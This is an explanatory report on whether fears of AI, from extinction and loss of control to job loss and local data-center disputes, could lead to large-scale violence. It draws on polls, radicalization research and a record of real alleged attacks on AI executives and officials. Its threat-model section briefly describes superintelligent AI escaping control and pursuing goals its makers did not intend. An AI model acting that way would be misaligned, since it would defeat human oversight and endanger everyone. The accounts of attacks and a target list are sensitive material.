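# Could fear of AI lead to large-scale violence? Which beliefs about AI risk might drive people, groups or states to desperate acts

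## The main fears about AI and the kinds of violence in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming, planning and research. Many people fear it. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others expect to lose their jobs, worry that a few company bosses will end up running the country, or do not want a data center (a large building full of the computers that run AI) near their homes. Most people with these fears do no more than vote, sign a petition or complain, but a very small number have turned to violence.

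Whether that small number could become large depends a good deal on the fear. A laid-off worker, a person convinced that humanity has two years left, and a general who expects a rival country to win the AI race have different reasons to act and very different means of doing so.

### Seven threat models

A threat model describes how AI could cause a given harm: what goes wrong, who causes it, who suffers and when. Researchers who study catastrophe tend to list only a few. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and favor an international halt to advanced AI. A list meant to explain violence also has to include harms that make people angry but will never kill them.

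The gravest fear is *loss of control and extinction*. In this scenario, a company builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and nobody can stop it from pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI ends humanity, usually in this way. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and some people in the industry share the fear. Alex Turner, who left a research job at Google DeepMind in June 2026, said in remarks reported by Common Dreams that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet."

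In a *gradual loss of human influence*, companies, courts, armies and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or better at making them, until people no longer have the knowledge or the position to take those decisions back. This can happen without AI rebelling. The Russian newspaper Kommersant described a handover of this kind, to systems whose actions people cannot deliberately control, as a more immediate danger than an intentional attack by AI.

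In a *seizure of power by a few*, the AI obeys its owners, and they use it to take control. Coups and dictatorships have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and police, but a leader with capable enough AI would need far fewer of them. The most extreme version of this fear is a stable worldwide regime that nobody can remove.

*Misuse by criminals or terrorists* covers people who use AI to do harm they couldn't do without it. Hacking is an everyday example, while the standard worst case is an attack with biological weapons.

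It is mainly governments that fear *a rival state's dominance*. If AI gave one country a decisive military advantage, other countries would have to accept its terms. Barnett and Scher think governments might take substantial action against a rival's AI projects to prevent this.

*Mass job loss* is the fear with the most public forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that as many as half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years (Ticong, 2025, *71% of Americans Say AI Could 'Put People Out of Work Permanently'*). In 2026 he warned of an "unusually painful" disruption (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The World Economic Forum, by contrast, estimates that 92 million jobs could be lost worldwide by 2030 while 170 million new ones are created (Ticong, 2025).

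*Local or personal harm* is the smallest in scale and the easiest to see. Examples include a data center that raises electricity bills, harassment with faked images, and a chatbot that hurts a family member.

The table gives a rough version of what people who hold each fear tend to believe. It is not a forecast.

| Threat model | Size of harm | Timing | Who gets the blame | Reversible? | Would delay help? |
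|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | Everyone, and all later generations | Years to a few decades | AI companies and their researchers | No | Yes, if researchers use the time to make AI safe |
| Gradual loss of influence | Whole societies | Decades, perhaps already under way | Nobody in particular | Less so each year | Partly |
| Seizure of power by a few | One country, possibly the world | Years | Company heads and political leaders | Very hard | Only if checks on power improve meanwhile |
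| Misuse | One victim to millions | Now for hacking, later for the worst weapons | The attacker, then the company that released the AI | Money yes, deaths no | Yes, it gives defenders time |
| A rival state's dominance | A nation's independence | Years | The rival government | Hard | Only if the rival delays too |
| Mass job loss | Millions of livelihoods | Now to about ten years | Employers and AI companies | Mostly, with new work or income | It eases the shock |
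| Local or personal harm | A person, a family, a neighborhood | Now | The developer, local officials or the maker of a product | Often | Less than cancelling the project |

Barnett and Scher tried to answer the question of delay systematically by rating their four risks under several possible futures. With an international halt in place, they rated the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and authoritarian lock-in as medium. If the US government instead raced to control AI worldwide, they rated loss of control, war and lock-in as high, and misuse as low. Both already want a halt, so their ratings are better evidence of the reasoning behind the extinction fear than of what would happen.

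People who fear a rival such as China want their own side to develop AI faster, while those who fear extinction want everyone to slow down. Many people have both fears. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 US adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

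Blame matters because an attacker needs someone or something to attack. Extinction, job loss and seizure of power have more obvious culprits than gradual loss of influence, since a few companies with famous chief executives build the leading systems. The public is already suspicious of these companies. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Such distrust is a normal political opinion, not a sign of extremism, but it makes these leaders the people someone would think of when looking for a person to hold responsible.

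### Six scales of violence

"Violence over AI" could mean a nasty email or a nuclear exchange, so the word needs sorting as well.

| Scale | What it covers | Who could do it | Large-scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Words or acts meant to make people fear harm | One person | No |
| Property damage | Vandalism, arson or sabotage aimed at things | One person, a small group or a state | No |
| A single attack on people | One attempt to injure or kill | Usually one person or a few | No |
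| A sustained campaign | Repeated attacks over months or years in the same cause | An organized group, or strangers who copy one another | Yes, if the attacks are deadly |
| Mass unrest | Riots and street fighting | Crowds, and the forces sent against them | Yes, if many people die |
| War | Armed conflict between states or inside one | Governments and armies | Yes |

Large-scale violence here means a sustained campaign of deadly attacks, mass unrest with many deaths, or war. The table leaves out marches, strikes, boycotts and sit-ins because they are not violence.

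The cut-off is awkward because a single attack could kill dozens of people without counting as large-scale violence, while a campaign that killed fewer would count. It excludes single attacks because one person in an unusual state of mind can carry one out, and such an attack doesn't show that a movement or a country is ready for more violence. A campaign or a riot takes many people, or a few who keep going, and a war takes a government, so these need separate explanations.

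The rows are also not stages that must occur in order. A government that fears a rival's AI can go to war even if no citizen has sent a threat, and people who have never thought about extinction could start mass unrest over lost jobs. Some acts also change category later. If a state sabotages a foreign data center, the act is property damage at first, but it becomes part of an armed conflict if the other state responds with military force.

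### How common the fears are

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports the broadest recent measure, a poll that ABC ran with the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos on October 9–13, 2026. According to the method note that The Pulse of NH printed with the story, Ipsos questioned 2,545 US adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points. Several questions went to only half the sample, which widens the margin to 2.8 points.

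Respondents judged how much risk "the growth of AI" carried of various outcomes. The shares who answered "high risk" were:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the elimination of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for increasing economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

Among Democrats, 40% chose "high risk" of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The pollsters asked about "U.S. dominance in AI technology" as a possible benefit, and 30% saw a big chance of it. They did not ask about a rival's dominance as a risk, though other countries could see U.S. dominance as a threat.

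ABC also found that 72% would oppose a new data center in their own community. When an earlier Quinnipiac University poll under the same title asked opponents for their reasons in March 2026, 72% named electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these objections requires a belief in superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* similarly treats the extinction and data-center polls as reflecting two distinct kinds of opposition.

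### Why a poll answer is not a settled conviction

The 33% is the share of people who picked one of the answers offered, so it should not be read as the share who believe that AI may well kill them. Polls that offered other answers got very different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. The firm Public First, polling 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September, gave respondents more levels of risk to choose from. According to The Blaze's article *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting only the first group gives 17%, while counting all three gives 63%. Quinnipiac University asked about concern that future AI could threaten human survival, and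 73% were very or somewhat concerned.

A burst of public warnings about AI before the September polls explains some of this. But ABC's 33% came after the same warnings, two weeks after Quinnipiac published its 73%, so most of the gap between the two results probably comes from differences in their questions.

In the survey Jain discusses, only 6% of voters placed AI among their two most important issues. A full 25% of all voters called extinction likely but left AI off that list, and only about 2% called extinction likely and included it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report from late October, lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. Jain's explanation for AI's low ranking is that the danger "stays theoretical" while people see no effect in their own lives.

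People are also more likely to expect AI to cut jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of people with a job were concerned that it would make their own obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. The personal fear is growing, though. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

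People also give answers about AI that seem inconsistent. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48% wanted a pause in development, so at least 15% saw the risk but did not ask for a pause. Politico's wider survey found that more than half of adults in each of six countries, including Germany and France, saw at least a moderate risk, as *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (Digi24, Romania) reported. But *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which between 41 and 45% of people in five European countries, also including Germany and France, were neutral or answered "don't know" about AI's merits. Those who were neutral probably don't firmly expect AI to destroy humanity.

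People also have older fears than AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three causes of human extinction they thought most likely. Nuclear war, which people have lived with as a threat for some eighty years, mostly without thinking about it, was chosen by 55%, and climate change by 34%.

The answers may still be sincere and informed. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from 55% in March, so general unease held steady over those months even if particular numbers vary. In the March poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Opinion could also harden quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls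 gave little indication of how voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

### The puzzle

A third of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, about 90 million people, report a high risk that AI will end humanity, and nearly twice as many report a high risk to jobs. Very few people have attacked anyone over either risk. Even a hundred attackers would be only about one in 900,000 of those who report a high risk of extinction.

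Weak conviction explains only part of the difference. Narrowing the 90 million to the 2% who both expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues still leaves several million people, nearly all of them peaceful. So even serious fear of AI is a very poor guide to who will become violent, and a rise in the poll numbers would not by itself mean a matching rise in attacks. War is an exception, because a few frightened officials with an army can start one.

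## How a fear turns into a violent act

Terrorism researchers have studied other causes in which only a few of the people who share a goal turn to violence. In Northern Ireland, many people marched for the same goals as the Provisional IRA, but hardly any of them took a direct part in its violence. After the September 11 attacks, American security officials wanted to know what happens to a person before an attack, and "radicalization" became the usual word for that process. Most of the research since then concerns jihadists, so it applies to fear of AI only by analogy.

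### Approving of violence and committing it

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that the word "radicalization" conflates two things. People can come to approve of violence, which is radicalization of opinion, or come to commit it, which is radicalization of action. The psychologists draw each as a pyramid with most people at the bottom.

The lowest level of the opinion pyramid holds people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathizers who believe in it but reject violence, then people who think violence is justified, and at the top a few who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. A person can skip levels, and someone high in one pyramid is not necessarily high in the other.

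Far more people hold radical ideas than act on them. Polls at the time found that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That came to about 50,000 adults in each country, while the number who had acted was perhaps in the hundreds. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Their estimate is rough, but it fits what psychologists know about extreme thoughts in general. In one survey, as many as 91% of college students reported having had homicidal thoughts.

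Some people also act without holding radical ideas. They join a violent group to follow a friend, avenge a relative, gain status or escape their own problems, and may adopt its ideology later. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that there are two kinds of lone attacker. Some are isolated, often depressed people with a grievance, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who mailed bombs to people he connected with modern technology. Others are socially normal people who feel unusually strong sympathy for victims and believe that they personally must stop the harm. This second kind is a problem for the model, because a strong opinion does seem to lead them directly to act.

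Lawful activism is not simply an early stage of terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a comparison of 58 homegrown terrorists with 28 Muslims who held radical views but were not violent. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, and more likely to have a job or to have studied at university. The samples were small, but the comparison does not support the idea that people who demonstrate against AI companies are moving toward violence against them.

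### What polls on violence measure

Polls can measure only the opinion pyramid, and they measure it badly. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports that 16% of the more than 20,000 American adults Gallup surveyed in the summer of 2025 thought it "sometimes OK" to use violence for a political goal. Among men aged 18 to 29 who often or always felt lonely, the figure was 45%. Gallup asked similar questions in 1970 and 1995 and got about 15% overall each time. Because the overall figure barely changed across such different periods, it can't explain why violence rises and falls.

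For *Support for Violence in the U.S.* (2025), Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, asked 502 adults whether citizens are ever justified in using violence for political goals, and 73 of them (14.5%) said they sometimes are. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Many named the American Revolution or the French Resistance, and others imagined a future military takeover. Only about 15 people had the present-day United States in mind, which is under 3% of the sample and about a fifth of those who had said violence is sometimes justified.

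IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary from the Ohio State institute where Kennedy works, adds that some members of online panels give bogus answers and that people tend to be less inhibited online. It also reports that answers became more polarized after the AI's questions, so the interviews may have changed some opinions as well as clarifying them. Kennedy calls the results preliminary, and 15 people are too few for a precise estimate, but 3% of American adults would be about eight million people.

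A real killing drew much more approval than these figures would suggest. In December 2024 a gunman in New York shot dead Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. About a week later, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. Emerson asked about this specific murder, so respondents were not judging a case like the French Resistance. Some may have been expressing anger at health insurers more than a wish for further killings, but the poll doesn't show how many. Supporters also raised money for the legal defense of Luigi Mangione, the man charged with the murder, and sold merchandise with his picture on it.

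If the poll is roughly right, millions of young Americans found the killing acceptable, yet no wave of attacks on insurance executives followed. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) notes that the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 had reportedly been inspired by Mangione. That is serious for the people attacked, but one alleged imitator is a tiny number compared with how many people found the killing acceptable.

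Approval could still matter by changing what a potential attacker expects other people to think. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more research on this, since beliefs about whether the public approves can encourage or discourage violence. Most people disapprove but rarely say so, while online praise is easy to see. Polls that exaggerate support for violence could further distort a potential attacker's view of public opinion.

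### Why a few people go further

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam gave an early and influential answer in *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005). He imagines a building whose stairs get narrower toward the top. Everyone who feels unfairly treated starts on the ground floor. Some climb to the first floor to look for ways to improve their situation. Those who find none become angry at the people they hold responsible (second floor), come to see terrorism as morally justified (third), join a terrorist group (fourth), and learn to see civilians on the other side as less than human (fifth).

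A translator who lost work to AI might start on the ground floor with millions of others. If a new job or a union agreement solved the problem, the translator would not go past the first floor.

The staircase model explains why so few people reach the top, but its fixed order is doubtful. Some recruits join a militant group through friends and adopt its beliefs afterwards, so they reach the fourth floor before the third. McCauley and Moskalenko also object that the model treats going from justifying violence to taking part in it as just one more step, although nearly everyone who justifies violence goes no further. Later reviewers found evidence for most of the individual processes but little for the movement from floor to floor.

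The psychological theory in *The Making of Violent Extremists* (Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, 2018) centers on the desire to matter, which it calls the quest for significance. Losing a job, being rejected or being humiliated can make this desire much stronger. In this theory, the desire leads to violence when combined with a narrative in which violence earns respect or meaning and a network of people who believe that narrative. Without that narrative and network, the same person might look for significance in a career, a religion or a peaceful campaign.

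The best evidence comes from *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016), a study of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States, some violent and some not. Economic losses, social losses and having radicalized friends were each associated with a higher likelihood of violence, but having radicalized family members was not. Because everyone in the sample was an offender, the study cannot be used to estimate how likely an ordinary person is to become violent after losing a job. That likelihood must be very low, given how many people lose jobs.

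Broader reviews have found mixed results. *Significance Quest*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance and moderately associated with narrative and network. The general need to feel significant, which nearly everyone has to some degree, had only a weak association. The results also depended on how researchers measured these factors. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2025) combined 75 samples with 30,082 people and found that psychological needs were positively associated with Islamist extremism but negatively associated with far-left extremism. Nobody knows which of these patterns violence over AI would follow.

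### Anger, contempt and powerlessness

Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) found in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* that the angriest people are often not the most dangerous. They distinguished anger, which usually aims to change what someone does and leaves room for reconciliation, from contempt, in which a person has given up on the other side. They also measured efficacy, the belief that one's group can achieve something.

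The first of three surveys asked 332 students in the German state of Hessen how likely they were to take part in various protests against tuition fees, from signing a legal complaint to arson. The second asked 156 Muslim students in India about the disadvantages Muslims face there and about their own sympathy for violence by Muslim groups. The third asked 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy, peaceful protest and attacks on soldiers and civilians.

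The table gives the simple correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Survey | Response | Anger | Contempt | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students | Willing to protest lawfully | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| German students | Willing to use violence | 0.02 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Indian Muslims | Sympathy for violence | 0.11 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| British Muslims | Willing to protest lawfully | 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
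| British Muslims | Support for violence against soldiers | 0.40 | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| British Muslims | Support for violence against civilians | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

Angry people are often contemptuous too, so Tausch and colleagues used regression to separate the two emotions. After that adjustment, contempt still predicted violent attitudes or intentions in all three surveys, but it no longer predicted lawful protest. Anger predicted lawful protest and had no link with violence in Germany or India, but among British Muslims it was associated with support for attacks on soldiers.

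The results for powerlessness were less consistent. German students who thought students could achieve little were slightly more willing to use violence, and British Muslims with little faith in the political system were more supportive of attacks on soldiers. The link was not statistically significant in India or for attacks on civilians. Later research is also mixed. Among people reacting to a court ruling, those who justified radical action thought their group was *more* effective.

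All of these effects on violence are small. In the German survey, the measured factors explained half of the variation in willingness to protest lawfully, but only 7% in willingness to use violence. The average score for violence was 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 7, so almost all the students had ruled it out. Each survey questioned people only once and asked about attitudes or intentions, not acts. Someone already attracted to violence might adopt contempt as an excuse for it, which would reverse the supposed cause and effect.

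Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerless may still turn to violence because they can think that voting and petitions are useless, or that their group as a whole is weak, and still expect a small militant group to get results. Whether someone has given up on lawful politics and whether they expect violence to work are therefore separate questions. Someone who expects neither to work has little political reason to act.

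### Grievances against technology

These theories would apply equally well to a dispute over land or religion. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, has looked at what is particular to technology. He describes three kinds of security that people may think it threatens:

- Material security is about income, exploitation and inequality.
- Ontological security is about identity, meaning and control over one's own life.
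- Existential security is about the survival of humanity, nature or civilization.

Mass job loss is mainly a material threat, although people whose skills become worthless can lose their identity as well as their salary. Gradual loss of human influence is mostly an ontological threat, and extinction is an existential one.

Anti-technology extremists tend to see all technology as one "mega-machine" that has reduced people to parts. They have attacked both its infrastructure and the people who represent it. Lubrano sees a quiet rise in such extremism over the past fifteen years, but he says no comprehensive global database of the attacks exists. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the apparent rise comes from more violence and how much from people noticing it more.

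In April 2026 the terrorism scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage extended this work to AI, grouping the grievances into three domains. The economic domain covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the electricity and water that data centers use. The state and institutional power domain covers surveillance, military AI, weak regulation and the risk of extinction. The social and personal domain includes loneliness, loss of identity and direct injuries, such as a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person's delusions. AI may create a grievance, make an old one worse, or give people with unrelated grievances something in common to blame.

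The most original part of this framework is the accountability gap, which arises when AI is used in a way that causes harm and no particular person seems responsible. For example, an algorithm might refuse someone's claim for benefits. The official who sends the letter did not make the decision, and the engineers who built the system had never heard of the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage argues that the blame remains in such cases and may shift to people, companies or buildings that visibly represent AI.

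That is plausible, but the gap could also make violence less likely. An attacker needs a target, and if nobody seems responsible, many people will probably give up, blame the economy or complain to the wrong office. There are few cases so far from which to judge how often people attack a substitute instead.

Veilleux-Lepage also points to the speed of change. Electricity took decades to reach nearly all American homes, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months. Courts, unions, regulators and retraining programs can turn a grievance into compensation or a new rule, but they take years. A person harmed in the meantime may conclude that these institutions will never help.

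Veilleux-Lepage cautions that the framework is theoretical, built from historical comparisons and a few early cases, mostly in North America, Britain and Western Europe. It has not been tested on a representative set of data and does not predict how often violence will happen. Veilleux-Lepage considers the grievances necessary for such violence but not sufficient, since hundreds of millions of people have them and fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them when the paper was written. The claim that they are necessary is probably too strong for individuals, because some people join in violence for a friend or for status. It makes more sense for a long campaign, which needs many people who share a cause.

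Both scholars also warn against treating criticism of AI as a sign of extremism. This would be unfair to peaceful critics and would give some of them a reason to think nobody will listen.

### Six conditions

Taken together, this research suggests six conditions that make political violence over AI more likely. Each depends on what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true.

| Condition | What the person believes | A belief that would weaken it |
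|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | AI will cause, or is causing, a terrible loss | "I'll be worse off, but I'll manage" |
| A near deadline | Soon it will be too late to prevent or undo the harm | "We have decades to sort this out" |
| A reachable culprit | Particular people, companies or places are responsible, and someone could act against them | "It's the whole economy" |
| Lawful routes that seem closed | Voting, courts, protest and negotiation will not work | "We could still win the next election" |
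| An act that seems to help | Violence would stop or delay the harm, or bring others to the cause | "Another company would just carry on" |
| A group or moral code that permits it | Friends, a movement or a principle make violence acceptable | "Killing people is wrong" |

The evidence for them is uneven. Closed routes have the broadest support, since they appear in Moghaddam's staircase, in some of the survey results on powerlessness and in Veilleux-Lepage's framework. Permission is close to what Kruglanski calls narrative and network. The deadline has the weakest support in these studies and rests mostly on common sense, because someone who thinks there is plenty of time can try another petition first. It probably matters most for a harm that has not happened yet, such as extinction. Someone who blames AI for the loss of a job or a child may want revenge even if there is no deadline and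 the violence wouldn't help anyone.

The six conditions are therefore a checklist for comparing fears, but they can't identify dangerous individuals. Most people who met all six would probably still do nothing, because they fear prison, have a family to look after or could not bring themselves to hurt anyone. Later sections apply the conditions to each fear.

The same conditions apply to governments, but the culprit is a rival state, the lawful routes are diplomacy and treaties, and permission comes from leaders, laws and military doctrine. Governments may also move from opinion to action much more easily because they already have armies.

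## The record of attacks and plots linked to AI

By December 2026, there were a handful of known cases of violence over AI, nearly all in North America. Most of what the public knows about the motives comes from prosecutors, the police or a few words that the attackers left behind.

This record covers acts that someone apparently committed or planned because of what AI is doing or might do. It leaves out attacks in which AI was only a tool, such as the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said the suspects had used an AI chat program for research, but a fertility clinic is an unlikely target for someone with a grievance against AI.

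### Fear of extinction: the attack on Sam Altman's home

The case with the clearest apparent link to fear of human extinction is the attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the most detailed public account of the accusation.

According to Villalobos, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Security staff had already put out the fire at the house, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters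 Not Guilty* (2026), and nobody was hurt at either place. Officials had not said by early May whether Altman was home.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the state charges, which include the two attempted murder counts and attempted arson of both the house and the occupied office building. Prosecutors allege that he meant to kill Altman and anyone else in the house, and that he had traveled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm is the firebomb, because US law classifies incendiary devices as firearms.

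He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5.

The evidence about Moreno-Gama's motive is a three-part document that police say they found on him. Villalobos reports that the first part announced that Moreno-Gama had killed or tried to kill Altman, called on others to commit similar crimes, and listed the names and addresses of what appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version of the document to people at his former college that day.

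If the document is genuine, it covers several of the six conditions, since it describes a grave and approaching harm, names culprits, and treats killing them as permissible. It is less clear whether he thought lawful routes had closed. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He may have given up on those measures, or acted for reasons that had little to do with whether they worked.

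The public has seen only the extracts of the document that Villalobos chose to show there was enough evidence for an arrest. Nobody had released the rest when Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* appeared in April. The extracts are good evidence that the accused man was thinking about extinction, but they don't reliably show what else was on his mind. Lubrano's report that he had been inspired by Luigi Mangione suggests that anger at powerful executives may also have played a part.

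The defense says he was seriously ill. His parents said soon after the attack that he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. Ward told reporters in April that he was autistic and in an acute crisis, and in May a judge granted her request for an evaluation. By the hearing on July 8, he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which in California lets some defendants get treatment instead of standing trial. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now being treated, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

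Psychosis would not rule out a motive connected with AI, since people with psychosis often draw their fears from what others around them are discussing. But if illness made the difference between worrying and attacking, the number of similar attacks would depend much less on how many people fear extinction than on how many of them become severely ill and go untreated.

At the July hearing, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. In California, a judge decides at this stage whether the evidence justifies a trial, so as of July no court had tested the prosecution's account.

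### Fear of extinction: the alarm over Sam Kirchner

Five months before the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a possible attack by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Stop AI is a small Oakland-based activist group, formed in 2024, that wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Police had arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in protest.

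One of Stop AI's leaders said that Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during an argument about the organization. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared a few days later. It then contacted OpenAI and the police because it feared he might attack the company. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Kirchner is known to have opposed AI, but any intention to attack OpenAI is not well documented. The only alleged violence is the punch against a fellow activist. The case therefore counts as an alarm rather than an attack or an established plot.

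The Stop AI case is also the only one in which activists tried to prevent violence. That fits the comparison described by McCauley and Moskalenko, in which nonviolent radicals were more likely than terrorists to have joined protests. After the attack on Altman's home, many organizations critical of AI also distanced themselves from it and from violence in general, according to a briefing by The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group.

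### Data centers: shots in Indianapolis and broken windows in Montreal

In the early hours of April 6, 2026, four days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson while he was inside. Gibson had supported a data center project in his district, and a note under his doormat read "No Data Centers." Reports mention no injuries.

Opposition to data centers is the most likely motive, given the note and the fact that Gibson had taken a side on a local project. But a note is weaker evidence than a suspect's own account. It shows what its author wanted people to believe, and it doesn't rule out that the shooter also had a personal quarrel with Gibson. The note also doesn't mention AI, so the shooter may have been angry only about something like electricity costs or water use.

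Commentators have often discussed the two attacks as a pair because they happened so close together. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* cautions that they do not prove that a unified movement exists. The attackers seem to have had different motives and kinds of target. One man allegedly tried to kill the head of a company because of concerns about the fate of humanity, while someone else, apparently motivated by a dispute over a building, shot at a local politician's home.

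In mid-September 2026, vandals in Montreal smashed the windows of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and covered its walls with graffiti. They also damaged another AI organization's building nearby. Police believed about ten people took part. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti Calling on Masses*, compiled this account from Canadian news reports, which describe no injuries.

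The vandals were clearly hostile to AI, since they chose two AI organizations and wrote their message on a wall. It is harder to tell which fear motivated them. Wilkins connects the damage to growing anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the only slogan the article quotes, "burn the data centers," could come from someone worried about extinction, jobs, electricity or the climate. Mila would also be an odd target for someone worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could destroy humanity. The vandals may not have known or cared about that.

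This is the only case in the record in which a group clearly acted together against AI organizations. The group attacked property, while individuals appear to have carried out the attacks on people's homes. A sustained campaign of deadly attacks would need both enough people and a willingness to kill, and no case so far has clearly had both.

### Two cases with a doubtful link to AI

The first is the foiled plot against the mixed martial arts event at the White House in June 2026. The target reveals little about the motive, since a crowd gathered around a president could attract an attacker with almost any political grievance. Only the suspects' own words or plans could show that AI was an important reason, so the plot is a weak basis for any conclusion about fear of AI.

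The second case matters much more to the count because people died. It involves the Zizians, a loose group that outsiders named after a blogger who wrote as "Ziz." Several of them came from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry that AI will cause extinction. They later fell out with that community. Their beliefs also included militant veganism and unusual theories about the mind and about never giving in to threats.

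Journalists have linked the group to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025. A California landlord shot one member dead during a fight in which, prosecutors say, members stabbed him. A few weeks later, another member's parents were killed at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 the landlord was stabbed to death, and a few days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

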